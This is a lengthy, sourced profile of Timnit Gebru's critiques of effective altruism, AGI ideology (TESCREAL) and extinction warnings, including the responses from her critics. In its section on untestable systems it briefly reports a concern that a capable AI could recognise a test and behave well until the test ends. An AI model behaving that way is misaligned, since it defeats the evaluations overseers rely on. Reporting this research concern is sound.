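# Timnit Gebru's X account and its critique of AGI ideology and existential-risk claims

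## From Google's Ethical AI team to a public quarrel with effective altruism, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the harm that AI systems do to people with little say in how companies build them. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020 and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year later. On Twitter, now X, she posts as @timnitGebru and regularly criticizes companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the effective altruism movement, and warnings that AI could destroy humanity. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that, in their view, drive the push to build AGI.

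Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, hypothetical or pursued as a goal, that could do most or all of the intellectual work humans do, though definitions differ. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. AI safety is research and advocacy meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, and many people who use the term are thinking of catastrophe.

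Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. The critic Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, quotes the Centre for Effective Altruism's own definition, which refers to combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason". The movement's favoured causes include providing bed nets against malaria, abolishing factory farming, and reducing existential risks such as rogue AI. Longtermism, an outgrowth of EA, holds that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the main one. Much of Gebru's hostility goes back to the expected-value calculation behind this view. If a trillion people could live in the future, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives in expectation, more than most charities can hope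 to save.

### Before the break

Gebru's Eritrean family lived in Addis Ababa. She left at 15, during the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, and reached the United States as a refugee. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) traces her path from audio circuits at Apple to a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford, where she used software to identify 22 million cars in street photographs of 200 American cities and correlated them with census and crime data. In the last chapter of her thesis, she warned that such work, including her own, suffered from algorithmic bias. She had already written on Facebook, after a 2016 conference where she counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and said she was worried about the field's "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance".

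That count led Gebru to co-found Black in AI, a group that aims to bring more Black researchers into the field. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, published Gender Shades, a test of commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The services were nearly perfect on white men but wrong about darker-skinned women as much as 35% of the time, probably because the photographs used to train them showed too many men and too many white and Western faces. IBM and Microsoft, whose products had failed, issued contrite statements. Gebru was working for Microsoft at the time. That September she joined Google to lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. The team had about a dozen members and some influence within the company. It helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to public figures and to offer it only to vetted media customers.

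### The paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, programs that learn to predict text from huge collections of it. Bender had not, so the two wrote a paper on the subject with Mitchell and four others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) draws on earlier findings, with no new experiments, to argue against building ever larger models by default.

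Bender and colleagues' first concern was the environmental impact of large models. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in 2019, and by 2021 the company's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion. An earlier study had put the emissions from one training procedure at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. That figure is an extreme case because it includes an automated search through many designs. A single training run of the basic BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. Bender and colleagues cared most about who would bear the harm, and asked whether it was fair for this to fall on people in the Maldives, whose islands may be under water by 2100, when the models were built for English and nobody was building comparable ones for their language, Dhivehi.

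"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also criticizes the training data. It argues that text from the web overrepresents people who are online the most and whose views already dominate, and that there is too much of it for anyone to check. The paper calls the result "documentation debt" and proposes that developers collect only as much data as they can afford to document.

The title comes from the paper's argument that a language model has access only to the form of language, not to what the words refer to. The model stitches together sequences of words according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves and are easily fooled. The paper cites researchers who got GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to write as a conspiracy theorist, and warns that such text would give extremists an easy way to fill their recruitment boards.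 It also cites the Israeli police's arrest of a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The claim about understanding is the one that needs the most care today. Bender and colleagues granted that models did well on comprehension tests but attributed this to surface cues in the tests. That was a fair reading of some results with BERT, but it is a poor guide to what models can do in 2026. The paper's warnings about cost, data and misuse do not depend on it.

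### Resigned or fired

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, knew in October that Gebru was writing the paper and told her he would learn from it. On 19 November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president, called Gebru into a video meeting and ordered her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then sent Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of the paper's supposed faults, which he could read aloud to Gebru but not give her. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page answer. Kacholia replied the next Monday, asking only for confirmation that Gebru had complied.

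On Tuesday, 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after making sure that her team could cope. The second went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. In it she told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, "because it doesn't make a difference", and to look for pressure from outside the company. The following night Kacholia rejected Gebru's terms and ended her employment immediately. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces in full the email to the women's list and Dean's later message to staff.

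Dean said that Gebru had resigned. He told staff that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. The reviewers then found, he said, that it ignored newer work on energy efficiency and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru had set conditions for staying, and Google declined them and accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru has always said that Google fired her.

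The two sides agree on most of the facts. Gebru did threaten to leave, but at a later date and after a handover. Kacholia answered that her departure "should happen faster than your email reflects", citing conduct "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager" in Gebru's message to the women's list. An employer accepting a resignation doesn't need a disciplinary reason, so "fired" is the better word. But "fired for the paper" is too simple, because Simonite could not establish who wanted the paper stopped or why. Some colleagues told him that Gebru's manner was far outside the norm at Google, while others saw resistance grow whenever research came near search and advertising. Dean's complaint about missing citations convinced few researchers, who were used to fixing such things in revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

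Gebru's dismissal became a public dispute through her posts on Twitter. On the Monday before her exit, she had posted a cryptic complaint about "censorship and intimidation" of AI ethics researchers. She then announced her firing on Twitter, and journalists worked from her posts. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, reported the next day that she blamed the email to the women's list. By that evening, more than 200 Google employees and a similar number of outsiders had signed an open letter, according to the radio station KUNC (2020). Dean began his message to staff by citing the "speculation and misunderstanding on social media". Within two weeks, the letter had over 2,600 signatures from inside the company and 4,300 from outside, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Google's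 chief executive, and the conference that had accepted the paper dropped the company as a sponsor.

Google fired Mitchell too, in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential documents out of the company. The published paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Gebru said in the Associated Press article *Ex-Google AI skeptic Timnit Gebru starts anew* (2022), "I don't think the paper would have made waves if they didn't fire me."

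### An institute of her own

Gebru concluded from the affair that researchers needed more choices than military funding or a corporate salary, as she told MIT Technology Review that December. By the following June she was raising funds for an independent institute. The institute, DAIR, opened on 2 December 2021, a year to the day after her exit. She wanted it to be "distributed", with researchers working from the places that AI affects. One of its first projects used satellite images to study the legacy of apartheid in South African townships. Raesetje Sefala, the fellow who ran it, had grown up in one. Gebru also wanted the law to treat technology companies like drug makers, requiring them to show that their products are safe instead of leaving the public to show that they are harmful.

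### Turning on effective altruism

Gebru liked EA money, a third kind of patronage, no better than the other two. By her own account, her dislike was old. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Torres, she recalls somebody explaining the movement to her more than ten years earlier. She thought that using data to give money away efficiently made people abstract. Later an acquaintance came back from an EA conference and told her that the investor Peter Thiel had given the keynote, urging the audience to work on AI in order to save the world. The acquaintance explained that even a minute chance of a superintelligent machine exterminating humanity outweighs everything else, because so many people could live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, and she says it was easy to ignore because people in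 the field laughed at such talk. That changed when believers came to fund and found the companies at the centre of the field. The Thiel story is second-hand and she told it a decade later, to an ally, so it is better evidence of how she sees the movement than of what Thiel said.

Gebru took the quarrel to Twitter after Torres, a former longtermist, published an essay against longtermism in the magazine *Aeon* in 2021. After an argument broke out over people who compared sentient AIs to people with disabilities, Gebru wrote a thread that quoted the essay and attacked both longtermism and the AI safety field. In other, blunter tweets, she wrote of "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit" and accused EA types in Silicon Valley of persuading themselves that the way they exploit people is the best thing they could be doing.

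Gebru's longer statement appeared in WIRED in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's most famous donor. While the press focused on the fraud, Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that it was missing how the ideology was now "driving the research agenda" in AI and "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems", all in the name of safety. In her account, EA donors fund much of the work that calls itself AI safety, so they define safety in terms of the danger they fear, a future machine out of control. The same fear leads them to fund laboratories that promise to build AGI carefully. Those laboratories then build larger models and their rivals hurry to keep up, so the donors help speed up the race they feared.

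### Following the money

The funding claim is the easiest to check. In the conversation with Torres, her example was Anthropic, which she said "got hundreds of millions of dollars from Effective Altruism". Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. Its first funding round raised $124 million and was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and longtime funder of existential-risk work. Anthropic also named as an investor Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds much of EA's grant-making. Bankman-Fried led the second round, of $580 million, which included two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. His share was $500 million, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). That is about 70% of the total raised in the two rounds.

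The sum is right, but "From Effective Altruism" is less exact. People in or near the movement bought shares, alongside others, such as the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who had no such tie. The largest stake also left the movement's hands in 2024, when FTX's bankruptcy managers sold it. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reports that the buyers were in line for that windfall when Anthropic went public in November 2026.

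The purpose of the second round fits Gebru's description closely. Anthropic, then a company of about 40 people, said it would spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a great deal of computing power, which it had to build in order to study. Moskovitz has since come to share part of her worry. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that he gave money to OpenAI early on, fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial, and then helped Anthropic get started. He says he invested "to promote safety", and he now fears that the company, and AI generally, is moving too fast for society to control.

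The wider claim, that EA was driving the research agenda of AI as a whole, is much weaker, and Gebru's own earlier paper is evidence against it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists twelve recent large language models, only one of them built by OpenAI. The others came from Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Facebook, Baidu and similar companies, which had plenty of commercial reasons to want better search and translation. Microsoft had also invested a billion dollars in OpenAI by 2020. Early EA money probably mattered a good deal to whether Anthropic existed, and so to how many serious competitors there were, but there would very likely have been a race without it.

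### Replies from inside the movement

On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, someone in the thread had asked for kind and thoughtful answers, since Gebru was a respected scientist and personal attacks would look bad. Several people thought she was attacking a caricature. One longtermist said they had read "a ton" of the literature and could not remember anyone seriously preferring a 0.0000001 per cent cut in existential risk to lifting a billion people out of poverty. The commenter allowed that some people surely had, but said the view was not mainstream. They also objected to guilt by association, and added that the case for working on AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today. This last point is a good one, because a substantial chance of catastrophe within a few decades would justify the work without counting the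 trillion future people. The dispute then depends on how large that chance is, which the commenters did not settle.

Another commenter was less conciliatory. An effective altruist had replied to Gebru on Twitter that of course people should also work on the present harms of technology. The commenter called this a needless concession, saying there were strong arguments that critics vastly overstate those harms, and that any credible cost-benefit analysis would probably rank them below global poverty, factory farming and existential risk. This partly supports Gebru's criticism, because the commenter gave low priority to the harms she has spent her career studying, though without abandoning the poor for the far future.

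Others wanted an alliance. One poster thought Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell showed the danger of leaving powerful technology to a few unaccountable firms, which ought to worry both camps, and said the two women deserved all possible support. After the WIRED essay, a commenter who thought Gebru was wrong about EA's motives proposed to respond by working on the harms she named, including the carbon footprint of training and the exploitation of the workers who prepare the data. The commenter added that they would not miss large language models if companies withdrew them from public use. The offer was generous, but it did not answer her main charge, that the movement was funding the systems that do the damage. An effective altruist who joined her work on carbon footprints would still belong to a movement whose donors owned shares in Anthropic.

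## The TESCREAL argument and its critics, 2023 to 2024

Gebru's 2022 WIRED essay traced the funding behind AI safety. She also wanted to know why the donors and founders cared about AGI, and she suspected that part of the answer was eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by influencing heredity. She approached Torres about writing a paper. The two recalled in their Truthdig conversation that the draft soon became unmanageable, because nearly everyone they discussed in it belonged to several overlapping movements. They had to explain each movement before making their argument, so they turned the list into an acronym.

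Gebru presented the TESCREAL argument in early 2023 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. In June, Torres (2023) wrote in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Gebru frequently mentioned the "TESCREAL" ideologies on social media. Gebru and Torres published their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. It makes a historical argument that the drive to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century eugenics and still carries its prejudices, and an engineering argument that nobody can make a system safe without first deciding what it is for.

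### Seven ideologies

Torres used Nick Bostrom as the worked example. Bostrom is the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. The right-hand column gives Bostrom's connections as Torres described them.

| Ideology | Central idea | Bostrom's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically enhance the human body and mind. | He is a transhumanist and first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms. |
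| Extropianism | Humanity should outgrow its biological limits; this was the first organized transhumanist movement, centred on Max More's Extropy Institute. | He took part in the 1990s. |
| Singularitarianism | Machines that improve themselves will far surpass human intelligence, and people should help to bring this about. | He anticipates such a "singularity". |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with technology, settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe. | He is a close colleague of Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. |
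| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and need to in order to handle questions as big as AI. | He has close ties to the community. |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning should decide how to do the most good. | His institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the main one. | He is one of its founders. |

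Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, a web forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009.

Torres makes four arguments for treating the seven ideologies as a single bundle. The later movements grew out of the earlier ones. The same people belong to several of them and, as Gebru added, go to the same conferences. Most of the movements share a utilitarian aim of adding up value and maximizing it. They also envision similar futures, in which people become digital, live forever and colonize space.

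### From eugenics to AGI

Torres divides the history of eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in Victorian Britain, tried to control who had children to make traits they approved of more common over generations. The second wave began with genetic engineering in the 1970s and aims to change people directly. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist and outspoken eugenicist, popularized the word in 1957, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Torres explains that if breeding or technology could produce the best possible humans, transhumanists saw no reason not to go further and create something beyond human.

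The last step in the argument concerns Goertzel, a computer scientist whom Torres credits with naming AGI in 2007. Gebru had expected the connection between AGI and eugenics to be roundabout, but after reading Goertzel's early book on AGI and his cosmist manifesto, she decided it was "direct", because he wanted AGI in order to create "post-humans that are not even human". She then traced the idea to AI companies, placing Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, in the TESCREAL bundle. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start the company.

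Gebru and Torres add that the old eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" and lead to systems that harm marginalized groups. As evidence of these prejudices, Torres said that leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ. Torres also pointed to a 1980s book in which Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of effective altruism, defended infanticide for some disabled babies.

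The evidence for the lineage is strong up to transhumanism and weaker after that. Gebru said that Goertzel "wasn't super influential in my space". The ambition to build a machine with general intelligence is also older than the modern transhumanist movement, since Alan Turing and John McCarthy were writing about thinking machines in the 1950s. Gebru sees eugenicist undertones in that early work too, but she said she had not found a direct link until she read Goertzel.

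Even a complete lineage would not show that anyone's present beliefs about AGI are false. Galton and his follower Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation largely to study heredity, but that doesn't invalidate Gebru's doctoral work, which used correlation to compare parked cars with census data. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the same kind of argument against the critics by tracing their rhetoric about millenarianism to theological and ideological writing of the early and middle twentieth century, and it doesn't refute them either.

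The origins of these ideas are better evidence of whether they cause harm than of whether they are true. If prejudices were passed down with the ideas, they could affect whom a company hires and whose complaints it takes seriously. But the paper claims that these attitudes result in harmful systems. Gebru's own best-known research, "Gender Shades" and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," suggests instead that bias comes largely from unrepresentative data, which people can collect whether or not they believe in post-humans. Showing that the ideology adds to the harm would require evidence that the AGI companies' products treat marginalized groups worse than comparable products from other firms.

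### The thread about Bengio

Gebru used the historical argument against Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May 2023, Bengio (2023) set out definitions and hypotheses about how an autonomous AI system might do catastrophic harm. He acknowledged that some people saw such risks as a distraction from harms already happening.

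In a thread on the social network Mastodon, Gebru wrote that Bengio had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle" by writing about "rogue AI" and citing Bostrom. She reproduced a 1996 email in which Bostrom told a mailing list that black people were "more stupid than whites", added that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. Bostrom had apologized in early 2023, but Gebru thought the apology was even worse. She also brought up the open letter for a pause in AI development, which cited Bostrom and which Bengio had signed, and Altman, who had written of Bostrom's influence on him. She told the field to start by "cleaning your own damn house".

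The email is as ugly as she says, and it is fair to ask why Bostrom kept his standing. But she greatly exaggerated when she wrote that his "entire career" had been about "dysgenic pressures", meaning the less intelligent having too many children. He included the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks, as one entry in a long list. None of this weakens Bengio's argument, although he cited Bostrom's work. Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could be catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity, and whether such a system is possible has nothing to do with race or IQ.

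Gebru found Bengio's change of mind hard to explain. She had known him for a long time, and his brother Samy had been her manager at Google. She told Torres that Bengio "was not in that bundle" until he talked to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter. Then he was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She took this as a sign of a secular religion, and wondered whether scientists wanted to feel important. A simpler explanation seems to be that he found the arguments convincing, especially since he had published them. His case also complicates the historical argument, because he came to fear AI after decades of work outside the movements that supposedly explain the fear.

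### One creed or several?

*The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan in June 2024, makes a detailed case against the acronym but grants that it picks out something real. Brennan compares the people it covers to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on very little, though a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in voting, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders see such shared premises, but objects to treating them as a creed, as if everyone who holds one of the seven ideas holds the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting anybody to become posthuman.

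The paper is more careful than this suggests. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper, includes a note that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to them. Gebru's thread included no such caveat and put Bengio "FULLY" in the bundle based on a citation of Bostrom.

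Brennan also argues that the real dispute is about facts. People who think AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, people who don't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is mostly right about those who think the danger is near and large, but one of Brennan's own examples shows that philosophy can matter. The longtermist Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan says that figure should perhaps make most people care a bit more about the climate, whereas a longtermist should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion living people amounts to eight million expected deaths, but longtermists also count future people. Torres cites an estimate of 10<sup>58</sup> possible future people, and a thousandth of that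 is 10<sup>55</sup>. A large risk would be urgent even without counting them, as a commenter on the EA Forum had argued, so the ethics matters most when the risk is small.

Brennan is harshest about Torres's call to slow or halt technological innovation, asking what would happen to premature babies who depend on machines. This objection has little force against Gebru, who calls herself a technologist and wants people to build different systems.

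Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made fun of the "C" in TESCREAL, which stands for cosmism. "I've never in my life met a Cosmist," he says in *The deep lore of Lighthaven with Oliver Habryka*, a podcast episode from December 2024, adding that apparently he was "great friends with them". Gebru herself said she did not know what cosmism was until she worked on the paper. The joke applies to only one part of the acronym, though, and Habryka also said the term was "trying to solve a real problem". His own name for his circle was the "extended rationalist slash effective altruism slash AI safety slash existential risk ecosystem", and he could see why people wanted something shorter. He would not use TESCREAL because he thought its authors had made it to smear the people it names.

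James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the acronym from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, published in June 2023, they called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he co-founded with Bostrom, and he and Sennesh were still criticizing the acronym in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* "Conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for an argument that relies on books, conferences and investments anyone can look up, and that doesn't need a secret plan. The complaint about incompatible tenets is stronger. Torres puts in one family both the doomers, who expect AGI to be catastrophic unless somebody stops it or makes it safe, and the accelerationists, who want it built fast. "Family disputes can be vicious," Torres told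 Religion News Service, and Torres thinks both sides want to fill the galaxies with our descendants. Even if they do, a shared dream about the distant future cannot explain why some people build AGI and others try to ban it. Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky is better evidence of a connection, because it shows that a doomer's writing helped start a company he would now like to stop. That supports a history of who influenced whom, which does not require a shared ideology.

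Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, objected to the history as well. He told Religion News Service that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and ignores "many other strands in the history of ...". He blamed the lack of serious scholarly engagement with it on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media "to attack anyone who disagrees with them". Torres replied that the term was fairly new and its use was growing, that being polemical was "in the eye of the beholder", and that there was good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous and powerful. This reply addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about missing history. Lazar overstates the lack of engagement, since Brennan, Hughes and Sennesh all engaged at length. Still, the Bengio thread is an example of the behavior he describes, and it might well discourage a scholar who saw it from writing about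 TESCREAL.

### Systems without a defined task

The engineering argument holds despite all this. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that developers cannot build a system for safety if its applications are "undefined". Engineers test a product against a statement of what it should do and under what conditions, such as the maximum load for a bridge. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No set of tests could cover that range of work, so a system might pass every test and still fail dangerously in an untested use. Gebru and Torres call such a system unscoped and urge researchers to work instead on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

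Gender Shades illustrates what Gebru and Torres want. The services it tested did one job with a checkable answer, so Gebru and Buolamwini could measure how often each one failed and for whom.

None of it depends on eugenics, and other researchers have reached similar conclusions without mentioning the subject. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed giving AI systems an "operational design domain", a term from driverless cars for the roads, speeds and weather in which a vehicle is meant to work. *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) urges researchers to pursue specific goals rather than AGI. Bengio holds a related view, and Gebru might have found an ally in him if she had focused less on his footnotes. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others said that governments should prepare for AI systems "that cannot be safely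 tested". Their reason is different, because they worry that a sufficiently capable system could recognize a test and behave well until it is over.

However, the claim that general systems cannot be tested is too strong. Developers can test a general model for particular dangers, such as helping people make weapons, and a hospital can test it on the one task it plans to use it for. These tests provide little evidence about other uses, but they are still worth doing. Giving up general systems would also be a loss, because much of their usefulness comes from not having to decide in advance what they are for.

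Even so, a reassuring test result can go out of date. Suppose a company tests a general model for one kind of catastrophe and judges the risk low, mainly because the model is not yet capable enough to do that much damage. That reason will weaken as the company's models improve, but it would still hold for a system that can do only one limited job. This is a better argument for building systems with defined tasks than anything in the history of eugenics.

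## The dispute over extinction warnings, 2023 to 2026

Gebru and Torres's history is about where the fear of AI came from. Gebru also argues that the companies building AI now profit from that fear. Her case rests on four claims that she and her allies often don't distinguish: extinction warnings exaggerate what AI can do, draw attention from harms that are already happening, help sell products, and win the companies weak rules that they enforce themselves. Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false.

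### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed it within days, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", among other research.

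That paper's four listed authors replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media so that people can recognize it, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered the discussion towards imaginary digital minds. They were not surprised to see such a letter from a longtermist organization, but they were dismayed by the number of computing professionals who had signed it.

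The core of their argument, in the summary that Gebru's institute, DAIR, posted with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, is that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". A company can be taken to court for deploying a faulty program, but there is no obvious defendant in a story about a machine that escapes human control. The authors wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

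Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). The largest listed supporter was Musk, whose foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and in July 2023 he announced a rival company, xAI. A pause for everyone ahead of him would have suited Musk but hurt OpenAI, so the letter is poor evidence that such warnings serve the industry as a whole.

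A second warning, published by the Center for AI Safety that May, fits Gebru's complaint better. Its single sentence called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it while continuing to build the technology. DAIR reissued its March statement in response. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, answered in PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that it would be "reckless to exclusively prioritize present harms".

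On 1 April 2024 Gebru stood in for Bender on the podcast that Bender hosts with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and joked that the institute was "going all in on AI safety". Hanna joined in, saying that AI was all-powerful after all. They soon moved on to a manifesto by the accelerationist Marc Andreessen. Hanna said his camp opposes the people who fear extinction but shares their belief that AI is very powerful, which she and Gebru rejected.

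### Bernie Sanders

In January 2026 Gebru posted on X about William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. In May she objected that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was adopting "doomer" views. Sanders, who had no stake in effective altruism, had hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Tegmark as a guest. Gebru's allies Bender and Hanna (2026) were also dismayed, and in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* they presented the panel as the latest step in his "descent into doomerism".

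Sanders kept his position, and in September he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. On 2 December he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and cited experts who think the survival of humanity is at stake (Novak, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse*).

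In an interview with the journalist Gil Duran, *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru said it had puzzled her that the same billionaires promise that AI will bring utopia and warn that it could kill everyone. She thinks the coded message is that AI will turn out well if "we, the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control it, and that it will be an apocalypse if anyone else does.

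This describes Anthropic's early case for building large models fairly well, but not the position of Sanders, who wants nobody to build superintelligence. Gebru's argument is strongest against people who build AI while saying it may kill everyone.

The argument could extend to Sanders. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that wildly exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the people selling it. A senator who says AI could end the human race may be giving the companies free publicity, whatever he intends, but his warning is criti-hype only if he is exaggerating.

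### What AI can do

In October, shortly after she won a Right Livelihood Award, Gebru told Democracy Now! that Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She told Duran that she keeps having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she replies that the burden of proof lies with those who claim such gods are coming.

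She also has a technical reason for doubt. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field is "corporate-driven and sloppy" and complained that researchers test systems on the data they trained them on. A high score shows very little if the test questions were in the training data.

This objection does not apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model, Claude. No model could have memorized the proof, because nobody had one. Nor does anyone have to trust Anthropic that it is correct, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge steered the work, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the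 finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

One theorem might be an outlier, but broader tests also show rapid progress. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task they complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for the best public models now. The tasks mostly involve software. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

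Gebru's phrase "faulty, unreliable systems" is still accurate in one respect, since a model fails half the time on tasks at the limit of its time horizon. But she tends to argue as if unreliable systems were also weak. A program that can do three days of an engineer's work but gets it wrong half the time is a reason to worry more about safety. Her interviews with Democracy Now! and Duran both came out before the proof and METR's report, so she was not ignoring them, but they have since overtaken the claim that the companies are mostly selling an illusion.

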